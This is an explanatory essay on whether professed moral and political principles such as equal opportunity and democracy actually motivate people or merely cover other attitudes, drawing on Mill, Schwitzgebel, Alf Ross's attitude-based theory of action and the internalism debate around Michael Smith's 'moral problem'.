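# Do general moral principles move people to act, or do they cover attitudes people do not hold?

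## What it means to hold a principle

People profess general moral and political principles, such as democracy or equal opportunity, and then often judge or act against them. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about whether these lapses show ordinary human weakness or show that people never held the principles they professed.

Suppose a manager named Inge says, "I believe in equal opportunity." She has one job to fill, and the applicants are her nephew and a better-qualified stranger. Her sentence states a general principle, which is a moral or political statement that covers many cases. When she concludes that the stranger, or the nephew, should get this job, she makes a specific judgment, which is a verdict on one case, person or policy. To act on her principle, Inge has to notice that the case falls under it, weigh it against whatever else matters to her, reach a verdict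 and carry it out, and she can go wrong at any of these steps.

### Belief, attitude and disposition

A belief represents how things are and can be true or false. If Inge believes that the stranger has ten years' experience and the true figure is four, her belief is false. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, held that attitudes and not principles drive conscious action. By an attitude he meant a state of will or feeling, such as approval or aversion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes the contrast between beliefs and attitudes as one of "direction of fit". A belief should fit the world, whereas the world should come to fit a state such as a wish. Inge's wish that the best applicant get the job goes unfulfilled if her nephew gets it, but it does not become false.

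Everyday English blurs the difference, because someone who says "I believe in equal opportunity" may not be reporting a belief. Non-cognitivism is the view that moral statements express attitudes or prescriptions, not beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, its defenders deny that such statements have truth conditions in any substantial sense. If Inge's principle is a belief, it could perhaps influence her will no more than a belief about the height of a mountain does, though whether a moral belief can be so inert is disputed. But if accepting the principle just is having an attitude, it is hard to see how she could accept it without being moved by it at all. It would be more natural to say that she uses the words without the state of mind they normally express.

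A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* gives the example of a glass vase, which is fragile even while it stands safely on a desk, because it is likely to shatter if someone drops it. To say that Inge holds a principle is likewise, at least partly, to say what she would do, think and feel if various applicants turned up.

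### Five readings of one sentence

Inge has said for years, at work and at home, that she believes in equal opportunity. At least five different things may be true of her.

Her principle may be operative, meaning that accepting it affects what she judges or does. For example, she hires the stranger and would not have done so without the principle. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare wrote in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that anyone who wholeheartedly accepts a moral rule is "likely to live, not merely talk, differently" from someone who does not.

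The principle may also influence a person but be outweighed. Inge feels that the stranger has a claim to the job, but she still hires her nephew because he has been out of work for two years and she promised his mother that she would help. Her principle still made her hesitate, and it would have led her to hire the stranger if her nephew had been less desperate or the gap between the two applicants had been wider.

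A person can also sincerely believe a principle without acting on it. John Stuart Mill gave the classic description of this in *On Liberty* (1859), using the Christians of his day as his example. They held it sacred that one should love one's neighbour as oneself and give to the poor, but he thought hardly one in a thousand judged his own conduct by these maxims rather than by the custom of his nation, class or religious denomination. Mill insisted that they were "not insincere". They believed the maxims in the way people believe what they have always heard praised and never heard discussed, and they found them useful against opponents. He partly blamed the lack of opposition, since people stop thinking about a doctrine once nobody contests it. If he was right, equal opportunity, which few people openly oppose, may well be another principle that people believe but do not apply to their own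 conduct.

Or the principle may be a rationalisation, a reason Inge supplies for a judgment or act that something else produced. She is fond of her nephew and wants him to have the job, so she looks for a justification. She tells herself that he never had a fair start in life, and that equal opportunity means giving people like him a chance. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give the example of a woman who gets a $20 bill from a newspaper seller instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, and quickly concludes that the seller is a fool, that his papers have been wet and that everyone does the same. Had she watched someone else pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Rationalisation in their sense differs from lying because the person must accept, at least for the moment, that the reasons support the conclusion.

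In the remaining case, Inge professes the principle only for show. She knows that it does not guide her, but professes it because people think well of those who do. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) records a long tradition that defines hypocrisy as advocating principles one is not really committed to, in order to mislead or manipulate others. A professed principle is verbal cover when it hides or decorates other attitudes and has no effect of its own on what the speaker judges or does. Both the rationaliser and the pretender can use a principle as verbal cover, but the rationaliser does not notice doing so.

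### What each reading predicts

A single hiring decision will rarely show which of these descriptions fits Inge, because several of them allow the same choice. They imply different choices when the circumstances change, for example if choosing the stranger would cause a permanent break with her sister rather than an awkward family dinner, if nobody would ever learn who applied, or if the nephew turned out to be the better candidate.

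| Reading | The cost of choosing the stranger rises | Nobody will ever know | The nephew is the better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative | She still chooses the stranger, up to some limit | Same choice | She hires him for his qualifications |
| Operative but outweighed | She has already given way; only a lower cost would change her choice | Same choice, same regret | She hires him with relief, since nothing is left to weigh |
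| Believed but idle | She does what managers around her usually do | Little change, since habit needs no audience | She hires him if that is the custom |
| Rationalisation | She follows her liking and finds reasons to match | Same choice; she gives the reasons to herself | She hires him and now talks about merit |
| Show | She gives up the principle once looking fair costs more than it is worth to her | She hires whom she likes | She hires him and advertises his merits, or rejects him if the hire would look bad |

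How much Inge will sacrifice for her principle is not, by itself, a good way to separate these readings. Almost everyone gives way at some point, so her giving way doesn't show whether the principle moves her or she only pretends to hold it. It would help more to know whether she gives way sooner when nobody is looking. That test would expose a pretender but not an idle believer, who follows custom whether or not anyone is looking. If custom in Inge's trade favours open competition, the idle believer hires the stranger every time and looks exactly like a person of principle. Telling the two apart requires a case where custom and principle diverge, such as a trade in which everyone hires relatives.

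If the nephew is better qualified, he gets the job on nearly every reading. But a manager who cares about appearing fair may turn him down, because outsiders will see the family name and not the qualifications. A manager with an operative belief in equal opportunity has no reason to do that, and some reason not to.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two further tests for rationalisation. The first is whether the person would have kept roughly the same confidence in the conclusion, with another justification or none, if this one had not been available. The second is whether the justification would have seemed too weak to the person if they had lacked the preference. In Inge's case, it would suggest rationalisation if she would still have favoured her nephew had his childhood been comfortable, and if the argument about fair starts would not have convinced her on behalf of somebody else's nephew.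 This would not prove rationalisation, because even strongly motivated reasoners sometimes give up a conclusion when they can find no half-plausible case for it, and habitual rationalisers sometimes hit on a good reason.

### Same words, different principles

All five readings assume that Inge and her critics mean the same thing by "equal opportunity", but they may mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* calls it an essentially contested concept, and notes that people who generally agree on its value have quite different views of what it requires. On the least demanding view, opportunities are equal when no law or coercion keeps anyone from competing, so Inge may hire whomever she likes. A more demanding view, which still counts as "formal", also rules out nepotism and discrimination by race, sex or religion. A meritocratic view adds that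 the best-qualified applicant must get the job. John Rawls went further and asked that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, have the same prospects whatever social class they were born into.

The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical university admissions committee whose members all want equal opportunity. Some are content if the selection involves no explicit race or sex discrimination, others also want to end preferences for the children of alumni, and still others want to allow for the social disadvantages that leave some candidates less qualified. Somebody with this last concern might even side with the nephew if he grew up poor and the stranger went to expensive schools. In that case, Inge's talk of a fair start is a recognisable position, and she may have held it for years.

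People also disagree about where the principle applies. Navin (2017), in *Equality of opportunity*, reports that the principle's advocates disagree over whether it should regulate individual choices or only institutional arrangements. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject defines nepotism as giving relatives and friends what should be public offices. An owner who thinks that equal opportunity binds schools and the civil service, but not a family shop, can hire her nephew without contradicting herself. People can also disagree about what "better qualified" means. Some qualifications consist in other people's reactions, which range from innocent (audiences find a comedian funny) to troubling (bigoted customers will accept a waiter).

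The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of fitting family ties into the principle. One can say that favouring relatives makes opportunities unequal but that the value of family life sometimes justifies the loss. Or one can build that value into the principle, so that a justified favour does not breach it. The encyclopedia adds that the difference need not be one of substance, so "operative but outweighed" and "means something else by it" can both describe Inge. Neither description allows her to favour relatives however she likes. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend some partiality of parents towards their children because activities like reading bedtime stories sustain a loving relationship, but they doubt that trust funds or expensive private schools are essential to it. A job for a nephew seems similarly inessential to a loving family relationship.

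Appealing to different meanings is risky because a suitable definition can excuse any conduct. What Inge said before her nephew applied, and what she says about other people, can help show whether she is making an excuse. If she has always exempted family firms, and doesn't object when a competitor hires his niece, she probably does mean something different from her critics. If she first thinks of the exemption when her nephew applies, she is more likely rationalising.

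### Why a lapse does not settle the matter

Inge may still hold the principle even though she hired her nephew. Something else may have outweighed it, or she may understand it differently. The philosophers Isserow and Klein point out that people's words and actions often do not match, and that many of these mismatches come from a change of mind or from weakness of will, as when someone praises a diet for weeks and then eats the cake. Inattention can also explain a mismatch. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes a driver who reads that a bridge has closed and the next morning drives straight towards it.

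Hare's theory of moral language leaves less room than most for people to fail to act on principles they hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on his theory, sincere assent to "I ought to do this" involves an overriding desire to do it and, where the act seems practicable, an intention to do it. The obvious objection is that people do think they ought to do things they have no intention of doing. Hare first replied that such people may be psychologically incapable of acting, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later accepted that different things go wrong in different cases.

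One lapse proves little because a disposition can fail to show itself on a given occasion. Schwitzgebel borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will tend to skate warily, warn other skaters, shudder and imagine disasters. If he fails to warn them because he would enjoy seeing them fall in, he still believes that the ice is thin. A believer may fail to show any one of these responses when some special condition excuses it. But excuses must have a limit, or one could credit anybody with any belief. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to refuse an excuse when accepting it would make the general description useless. Hiring one desperate nephew may count as a special condition, but once Inge has hired four relatives, "Inge hires on merit" no longer helps anyone predict what she will do.

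Some people fit neither description. Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But her Black students never look bright to her, and when she sits on a hiring committee, it takes more evidence to convince her that a Black applicant is clever. On one view, which Marley-Payne calls "intellectualism" and rejects in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Juliet believes what she says, and her reactions are something other than belief. On the opposite view, her reactions show what she believes. Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet is in between, so that neither "she believes it" nor "she does not" is quite right, and a careful observer has to say in which respects she reacts as an egalitarian and in which she does not.

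Mill's idle believers raise the same difficulty. An intellectualist can agree with Mill that they believe their maxims, but *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends the view that belief requires suitable conduct, so people who merely assent may not fully believe. In everyday life a rougher answer is often enough, and the right answer depends on who is asking. A colleague who wonders what Inge will say at a meeting about hiring rules can assume that she believes in equal opportunity, but a stranger deciding whether to apply should find out whom she hired last time.

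## Ross's argument that attitudes, not principles, drive action

Alf Ross (1899–1979) was a professor of law in Copenhagen who also wrote about ethics and democracy. In his theory of action, people act on what they want, like or dislike, which would explain how someone like Inge can profess equal opportunity for years and then hire her nephew. Information about the applicants can guide her choice but cannot motivate it, and a principle that matches nothing she wants or approves of will not affect whom she hires.

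### The background in Uppsala and America

According to Serpe (2015), in *Presentación*, Ross studied under the legal theorist Hans Kelsen in Vienna and the philosopher Axel Hägerström in Uppsala. Hägerström had argued in his 1911 inaugural lecture that moral judgments are neither true nor false. In his view, someone who calls an act wrong joins an idea of the act to a feeling about it, and the grammar of the sentence makes the feeling look like a property of the act. Lundstedt, Olivecrona and Ross applied this skepticism to law. According to Sherbaniuk, in *Scandinavian Realism*, the four differed in detail but all wanted to remove metaphysics from law and study facts known from experience and observation. They therefore rejected natural law, the idea that some laws bind everyone whether or not any society has enacted them.

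The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed a similar view of moral language in the 1930s and 1940s. He pointed out that two people can agree about all the facts and still disagree because their attitudes differ. He also held that many words have both a descriptive meaning, which picks out certain things, and an emotive meaning, which is their power to express and arouse feelings. In a 1938 article he described "persuasive definitions", which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning but leave its emotive meaning largely unchanged. For example, a speaker whose audience admires "culture" may say that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, not wide reading. If the definition succeeds, the audience transfers its admiration to imaginative sensitivity.

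Ross attacked a manoeuvre of this kind in a 1970 newspaper article on Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher whom many radical students admired. Marcuse had written that a genuine work of art cannot support oppression, and that any work that does is "pseudo-art". Ross (1974), in *Demokrati, magt og ret* ("Democracy, Power and Law"), a collection of his newspaper articles, called this intellectual humbug. Marcuse counted only revolutionary art as art, so no fact could count against his claim that all art is revolutionary. Ross objected similarly to Marcuse's "liberating tolerance", which meant tolerating movements of the left and not those of the right. A reader who admires tolerance may agree before noticing that the word has changed meaning.

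### Why knowledge cannot supply a motive

Ross gives the clearest short statement of the theory in *Idea czystości nauki a nauki społeczne* (1973), an article on the purity of science. He begins by claiming that every intentional act involves both an attitude and a belief. Attitudes come in opposed pairs, such as attraction and repulsion. A belief may concern a single fact or a whole scientific theory, and the person need only think it probable.

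Ross gives the example of a decision to become a vegetarian. It may result from an attitude, the wish to stay healthy, together with a belief that eating meat is harmful. If a man learns that meat is harmless, he still wants to be healthy, but that wish no longer gives him a reason to avoid meat. If he instead stops caring about his health, warnings that meat is harmful will not lead him to avoid it.

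Ross concludes that knowledge never provides the impulse to act, though it can direct a person's actions once they have a motive. Science therefore cannot issue commands that hold for everyone regardless of what they want. It can only give conditional advice, such as "if you want to stay healthy, avoid meat", which has force for someone who already wants to stay healthy. Suppose a consultant shows Inge, a manager, that firms lose money when managers hire relatives. The figures may change her decision if she cares about the firm's profits, but not if she only cares about helping her nephew.

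Ross lists his starting point among the article's assumptions and says that giving his reasons for it would take him too far. It belongs to a tradition that goes back to David Hume. Anyone who thinks that recognising a duty can move a person without any prior desire will reject it. The vegetarian example doesn't decide between the two views, because the belief in it is about nutrition. Another vegetarian might say that it is wrong to kill animals for food. Both sides would expect her to avoid meat, but Ross would class her disapproval as an attitude, whereas his opponent would say that a moral belief moves her.

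The slogan that attitudes, not principles, drive action also goes further than this argument. Ross contrasts attitudes with beliefs and knowledge, and a principle could fall on either side of that line. If accepting a principle involves approving of some acts and disapproving of others, then it can move people as any other attitude can. Ross seems to have thought that some principles do. In an essay on how to govern universities, he wrote that to will something one must choose, and that choosing presupposes fundamental valuations, principles and ideas, which determine the choice. His theory of law also relies on principles that influence action. Millard (2013), in *Alf Ross and Realist Conceptions of Legislation*, quotes Ross's description of the judge as someone "governed and motivated by a normative ideology". It is therefore more accurate to say that, for Ross, a principle moves people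 only if they have the attitude that goes with it, and that reciting or understanding it is not enough.

### Argument and persuasion

Because action depends on both beliefs and attitudes, there are two ways to influence what others do. Ross uses "argument" for an attempt to change someone's beliefs in the hope that their conduct will follow, and "persuasion" for an attempt to change their attitudes directly. Persuasion is possible because people can catch emotions from one another. A persuader can use gestures, facial expressions and mood as well as words, and uses the words to express a feeling rather than to describe anything. A colleague who tells Inge that the stranger has ten years' experience is using argument, while one who says "How could you do that to her?" in a shocked voice is using persuasion.

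Ross thought that scientists, when they speak as scientists, should only argue. They may state their own valuations, but should make clear that these lack the authority of science. He applied this rule to itself, saying that part of it follows from the meaning of "science" and the rest is a demand for professional honesty. He presented that demand as an expression of his own attitude, not as a truth, and said he expected most scientists to share it on reflection.

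Keeping to the rule is harder in the social sciences, because people have strong feelings about human affairs. Ross remarked that mathematics might have the same trouble if some mathematicians were fond of circles and others of squares. He took his main evidence from the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, who later became known for contrasting Americans' general valuations with their specific ones. Myrdal had shown that economists' basic terms, such as "equilibrium", "the public good" and "harmony of interests", contain hidden value judgments. Ross's remedy was for scholars to state openly which valuations they assume. Telling them to stick to the facts does not solve the problem, since they need some interest to select facts at all.

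Beliefs and attitudes also affect each other, which complicates the division between them. Ross says that attitudes to social questions are usually vague because the beliefs that go with them are uncertain. People often know too little about the state of society, or about what causes what, to say definitely what they would want. He notes that nobody made full employment a political goal as long as people regarded economic crises as inevitable natural events. Once they learned that governments might prevent mass unemployment, they could want governments to do so, so knowledge helped to set the goal as well as to find the means.

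Ross could answer the objection that knowledge has now supplied a motive by saying that people had always disliked unemployment, and that the new knowledge turned a resigned dislike into a demand. This answer is reasonable, but it shows how loosely an attitude can be connected to any particular act. A citizen who says she favours equal opportunity may have a real but unfinished attitude. She doesn't know whether removing names from job applications would help or harm poor applicants, so she has no definite policy to favour. If she later opposes such a measure, she need not have been insincere. Ross's point about vagueness thus gives an innocent explanation for some of the gap between general principles and specific judgments.

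### Banging on the table

Ross's best-known application of the theory concerns justice. In *On Law and Justice*, Ross (1959) compared an appeal to justice with banging on the table. Someone who says "this is unjust" in a dispute shows how strongly they feel and makes their demand absolute, but gives the other side nothing to discuss. Ross wrote that people have fought all wars in the name of justice, and that every social class invokes it against the others. He found it suspicious that one idea could be used to support any cause.

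His analysis leaves the idea of justice some content. Justice in the formal sense requires people to treat like cases alike, but it leaves them to choose which likenesses matter, such as need, merit, effort or rank. Inge's sister can say that justice favours the nephew because he has had the harder life, and the stranger can say that it favours her own claim because she has the better record. Each has treated like cases alike by her own standard. Appealing to justice does not help them choose between the standards, and it may well make both of them angrier.

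The Danish legal theorist Stig Jørgensen thought that Ross had excluded justice by definition. Jørgensen argued in *Retfærdighed og ret II* (1991) that Ross built his theory on logical empiricism, which ties the meaning of statements to observation, and therefore had to remove justice from legal science as a concept that refers to nothing. Jørgensen preferred a theory that recognises several functions of law.

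When a newspaper asked Ross in 1974 what he believed in, he said he believed strongly in justice as the virtue of a judge, a willingness to settle conflicts fairly and impartially under existing rules or principles, but not in justice as an ideal of "equal" distribution of good and bad things among people. Everyone acts as a judge when making claims on other people or reproaching them, and one can train oneself to do it well. By this standard, Inge's sister and the stranger could at least ask which rule the firm had announced before either applicant appeared. Ross therefore thought that a quite general principle, impartiality in applying rules, could guide conduct if a person practised it.

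### What a lawmaker's adviser should study

The theory has practical consequences for experts who advise lawmakers. Ross gave the name "legal politics" to the use of law as a technique for achieving any social aim. Millard reports that Ross told advisers to begin with the objectives and attitudes that actually predominate in influential social groups, since these determine what the legislature will do. The adviser then works out causes and effects, such as how the rules on damages affect the care people take and whether liability insurance changes this.

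Ross describes the opening stage in more detail in the article on purity. The adviser looks for the attitudes expressed in the interests, sympathies, aspirations and ideologies of the groups that lead society. Before using these attitudes as premises, he has to check whether the various aims are compatible and whether they depend on mistaken beliefs. He may also point out which aims the people in power would set themselves if they understood the facts better. The resulting premises remain hypothetical, because he accepts them for the sake of the inquiry and need not share them.

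Ross compared the adviser with applied natural scientists. A nuclear physicist can work out how to build an atomic bomb without approving of it, and an engineer could develop a science of glass pyramids if there were demand for them. But Ross thought "social engineering" would never match real engineering, because politicians always pursue many goods that have no common measure. They cannot fight unemployment in isolation from inflation, defence and the balance of trade, so even complete knowledge would leave them with a choice that calculation cannot settle. He described experts as one-eyed by profession and thought a politician would benefit from a wider view.

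Ross advised starting from the attitudes of the powerful because scholars who want influence must work with aims that powerful people hold. This advice can sound servile. He added in a footnote that a scholar may want to change the prevailing attitudes, but will then act as a reformer, a revolutionary or a prophet and not as a scientist. This answers the charge that he confused science with politics, but not the objection that an expert should sometimes refuse the work. His example of the atomic bomb is unlikely to reassure anyone who raises that objection.

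Ross tells advisers to study attitudes, in Millard's summary, "not as general interests or principles" but as the tangible products of the dominant ideology and of the interests that groups share or fight over. Suppose a minister declares that her government stands for equal opportunity. One adviser takes the declaration as his premise and drafts a law against inherited advantage. Another, following Ross, first finds out what the governing parties have funded, fought over and traded away, and discovers that most of their voters own houses they mean to leave to their children.

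### Did Ross say that democracy and equal opportunity are empty words?

Those words are Millard's, not Ross's, but they resemble a charge often linked with Ross, that people who profess general principles such as democracy and equal opportunity often express no attitude they actually have. The article on purity contains no such passage, and it is uncertain whether Ross ever made the charge in that form. The exact wording of quotations from the 1959 English *On Law and Justice* also calls for some caution, because according to the description of the new translation, *On law and justice* (Ross, 2019), the earlier one was poor and abridged and misrepresented his views.

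Ross did say something similar about democracy. In the preface to his collected articles, he complains that people exploit the goodwill attached to the word by using it where it makes no sense. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that tenants who want permission to keep pets now demand "housing democracy". He thinks the word loses meaning the more people use it, and that it has become an honorific they invoke instead of thinking a problem through. He recalls that Hitler and Stalin each claimed to represent true democracy.

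Ross's longest example is Danish students' demand to help run the universities. The students appealed to democracy and asked for half the seats on every governing body. A 1970 law gave them half the seats on the study boards and a third on the other bodies. Ross objected that neither fraction follows from democratic principles. Taking the comparison with parliamentary elections seriously would mean giving everyone at the university one vote, including the cleaners and office staff, and letting them all vote on the appointment of professors, which almost nobody wanted. He also thought the comparison was misguided, because a university is a public institution that serves the whole country, and nobody proposes to let passengers run the railways or prisoners run the prisons. He suspected that students' votes would often follow political ideology or a wish for shorter reading lists.

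If Ross was right, these students' talk of "democracy" was cover for other attitudes. But their refusal to apply the principle fully is weak evidence for this. They may have held a narrower principle, for instance that people should have a say in decisions that shape their working day, and weighed it against the professors' expertise. Ross wanted universities to hear students through elected advisory councils, because students know best how the teaching affects them.

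Ross set out his idea of democracy in *Why Democracy?*, published in Danish in 1946. The book has a section on democracy as an attitude and on the abuse of the word. He later said he aimed to distil the principles and ideals behind a form of government. At the time, the theologian Hal Koch was urging Danes to think of democracy as a way of life centred on conversation. Ross preferred to use the word for a method of governing a state, although he allowed that people also use it where related ideals appear in other parts of life. A narrow definition makes the word harder to abuse, because a government either does or does not hold elections it can lose.

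Ross does not discuss equal opportunity in a comparable way in these essays. His doubts about "equal" distribution concern justice, and someone can reject an equal distribution of goods and still want open competition for jobs. The charge against equal opportunity therefore extends his theory and needs support other than his authority.

### Can a principle express no attitude?

The theory that moral words express attitudes seems to rule out the charge that general principles cover attitudes people do not hold. On this theory, anyone who says that everyone should have an equal opportunity expresses an attitude by saying so, and every other principle expresses one too.

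One reply distinguishes what a sentence conventionally expresses from what the speaker feels. "I'm so sorry" expresses regret, but a shop assistant can say it without regretting anything. Likewise, a moral sentence can be the standard way to express approval even when a particular speaker doesn't approve. Ross's account of persuasion allows for this, because persuaders use the suggestive power of expressed emotion, and an audience can come to feel an emotion that the speaker only pretends to feel.

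Stevenson's distinction between emotive and descriptive meaning helps explain sincere speakers. A word can keep its emotive meaning when its descriptive meaning has become so loose that it excludes almost nothing. Someone who responds warmly to the word "democracy" does have an attitude, but it may be toward the word and a vague picture of free people rather than any particular institution. That attitude may not include a willingness to accept losing an election. Inge may respond just as warmly to "equal opportunity" and have no inclination to give the stranger the job.

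This reply keeps the charge but weakens it. Almost every professed principle expresses some attitude, but a speaker may have no attitude towards the acts the principle requires, or one too vague or weak to affect what they do. The charge then applies to speakers rather than principles. It may be true of Inge and false of a colleague who uses the same words, and Ross's theory gives no estimate of how many people resemble Inge.

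### How could anyone identify the real attitudes?

Ross's adviser has to know which attitudes influential people actually hold. Millard objects that legal politics would therefore need a systematic sociology of law, which does not exist. Ross urged scholars to build one but could point only to small beginnings. In the meantime, he let lawyers rely on common experience of life, supplemented by any available statistics. He also admitted that interpretation and subjectivity were inevitable, and he warned the lawyer against becoming a "high priest". Millard concludes that legal politics, as Ross describes it, is hardly possible in practice.

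Explaining actions by attitudes can also be circular. If Inge hires her nephew over a stranger, an observer can say that her real attitude was family loyalty, but if she had hired the stranger, the same observer could have said it was fairness. Because this kind of explanation would fit either choice, it doesn't explain why she made the one she did.

The best reply comes from another part of Ross's work, his account of what makes a rule valid law. As Millard explains it, to call a rule valid is to predict that courts will base future decisions on it. Judges must also feel bound by the rule, since neither that feeling nor a pattern in their decisions is enough alone. One can likewise treat the claim that someone holds an attitude as a hypothesis that future conduct may refute. An observer who attributes family loyalty to Inge should predict what she will do when the next applicant is an old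 friend and not a relative, and should give up the hypothesis if she does something else.

This method works better for judges than for Inge, because courts decide many cases and publish their reasons, while a manager may fill three posts a year and explain none of the choices. It should also work better for parties and professions than for individuals, which helps Ross somewhat, since his adviser studies groups.

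The adviser's evidence also includes ideologies as well as interests. What a group professes is a fact about it, and nobody is entitled to dismiss it in advance as mere rhetoric. Ross was sometimes tempted to do so. In his 1974 answer to the newspaper, he wrote that he believed in people's limitless egoism as "a reality behind the phrases", but he offered this as a confession and did not try to defend it. An adviser who assumed such egoism from the start would be relying on an unstated premise, the fault that Ross and Myrdal found in economists. The theory of action does not require this assumption either. The table of contents of *On Law and Justice* lists moral attitudes separately from attitudes based on needs.

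On verbal cover, Millard adds that Ross assumed politicians would use an expert's advice as guidance and overlooked that they might use it as justification. For example, a minister who has already decided to abolish an inheritance tax can commission a report on opportunity and quote the pages that support his decision. Millard suspects that Ross's theory served a similar purpose. He finds it hard not to see legal politics as self-justification by Scandinavian lawyers, including Ross, who had taken part in social-democratic reforms. Millard may be right, but he infers this motive from how well the theory suited its supporters, and he thought Ross could not support that kind of inference.

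### How could Ross defend democracy?

Ross held that no moral or political directive follows from any description of the world, yet he spent decades defending democracy in print. He can seem to have relied on a moral truth that he officially denied.

In answering the newspaper's question, Ross distinguished several uses of the Danish phrase for "believe in". One can believe that the ferry will arrive within the hour, which means having decent reasons and some remaining doubt. Religious people may believe with complete certainty and without evidence. Believing in a cause or an ideal means holding it to be good and devoting oneself to it. Ross believed in democracy in that last sense, because he thought it gave human freedom and self-determination the best conditions. He hated Nazism and communism for denying people the right to speak and think freely. The distinction removes some of the puzzle,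 because a non-cognitivist can have such attitudes as readily as anyone else and only denies that they are reports of moral facts.

In 1962 Ross discussed whether a democracy should ban parties that want to abolish it, as West Germany had done with its Communist Party in 1956. He rejected attempts to deduce the answer from the principles of democracy, since no authoritative statement of those principles contains it. He thought neither side contradicted itself, and that appealing to natural rights didn't help because such rights support both positions equally well. In his view, one could only estimate the consequences from limited experience and judge them by one's basic valuations. He opposed bans in Scandinavia. He argued that a ban silences people without controlling their thoughts, and drives the party underground, where secrecy makes it more attractive. A country that protects its constitution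 from criticism might also come to protect private property from socialist criticism. Free speech had to hold "for Loki as well as for Thor", though an avowed enemy of democracy could not expect to become chief of police, and nobody had a right to incite violence.

Ross's polemic against Marcuse makes the same division between beliefs and attitudes. He called the belief in an objective moral truth, known to an enlightened minority, foolish and abominable. It was foolish because it ignored the logical gap between describing the world and saying how it ought to be, and abominable because such certainty had justified the worst persecutions in history. The first charge is an argument about beliefs, while the second expresses an attitude and supports it with historical facts. Those facts are weaker support than Ross supposed, since people who were certain of a moral truth have also risked their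 lives to hide victims of persecution.

The defence works only on people who already share some of Ross's valuations. Someone who values obedience more than self-determination could accept all his predictions and still want a dictatorship. Ross accepted this limit, and wrote that people can only set out the considerations that moved them in a political decision and explain why those were decisive. A Nazi who does not care about freedom is unlikely to give way on hearing that its value is an objective truth, so a critic who finds Ross's answer too weak may not achieve more in practice with a stronger theory.

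Ross's own conduct offers some evidence that his principle moved him to act. He detested communism but wanted communists in Scandinavia to keep their parties and newspapers. However, he expected a ban to fail, so by his own reckoning he gave up little by tolerating them. Knowing what he would have said about a ban he expected to work would tell us more.

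## Does judging something right necessarily move a person?

Ross's vegetarian avoids meat because he wants to stay healthy, and his belief about nutrition would not move him without that desire. A moral judgment seems different. If Inge concludes that it would be wrong to hire her nephew, most people expect that conclusion to motivate her at least a little, whatever else she wants. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2012) note in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that we are likely to doubt the sincerity of someone who says that eating meat is wrong but shows no reluctance to eat it. Philosophers disagree about whether the motivation belongs to the judgment itself or comes from a desire that most people happen to have. If it belongs to the judgment, nobody can sincerely make a moral judgment that doesn't motivate them at all.

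### Three claims that clash

The philosopher Michael Smith built his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) around three claims that each look true:

- Moral judgments are beliefs.
- Moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them.
- Beliefs never motivate anyone without the help of a desire.

They conflict if we also accept that a person can have any belief while lacking any particular desire. If Inge's verdict about her nephew is a belief, she could reach it without the desire needed to motivate her, so moral judgments would not necessarily motivate. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) wrote that this still seemed to him the central problem of metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true.

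Non-cognitivists, Ross among them, reject the first claim because they take a sincere moral judgment to express an attitude that already motivates. Externalists deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. As Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics*, they hold that a moral judgment motivates someone only if that person also has a relevant desire. Anti-Humeans deny that a belief always needs a separate desire to motivate, and so reject the view of motivation that philosophers trace to Hume. Some think that believing one ought to keep a promise moves a person directly. Others think that the belief produces a desire and the two then motivate the person together.

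The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sets out the argument between Humeans and anti-Humeans. Two people may agree that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet only one of them gives. Humeans conclude that something other than belief must differ between them. Anti-Humeans reply that the person who doesn't give may have further beliefs or stronger competing motives. Russ Shafer-Landau, an anti-Humean, describes a student who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, then discovers during a summer of carpentry that this is what she loves, and drops out. Her enrolment seems to come from a belief about her desires, since she never had the desire itself. A Humean can answer that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law is like, or that she wanted to please her parents.

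Each side can redescribe the other's examples in this way, and the dispute remains unsettled. But the two sides would try to change Inge's mind differently. Anti-Humeans think that people who lack moral motivation have failed to understand something, so they would try to help her understand the stranger's claim more fully. Humeans would look for something she already cares about, or try to get her to care about something new.

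### How strong is the link?

*Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) states a simple, unconditional form of motivational internalism: necessarily, if a person judges that it is wrong for her to do something, she is motivated, at least to some extent, to refrain from doing it. The words "to some extent" make the claim easier to defend. If Inge hires her nephew with a bad conscience, she is not a counterexample, because she had some motivation not to hire him, even though other motives outweighed it. Only a person who judged her own act wrong and had no motivation at all to refrain from it would refute the claim.

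Some people do seem completely indifferent to what they judge right. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and depressed people as everyday examples. Smith therefore limits the claim to people who are practically rational. On his version, someone who judges it right to do something in certain circumstances is either motivated to do it in those circumstances or practically irrational. He counts weakness of will and similar disturbances as irrationality.

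Smith supports this with a theory of what moral judgments are about. Roughly, Inge believes that she should hire the stranger if she believes that she would want herself to do so once her desires were immune to reasoned criticism. If she believes this but doesn't want to hire the stranger, her state of mind is incoherent, and a rational person would come to want to. Smith can therefore treat the judgment as a belief, keep a Humean account of action, and still say that the judgment motivates every rational person. In 2024 he still defended this kind of solution, although he had abandoned his earlier account of what makes a basic desire open to criticism.

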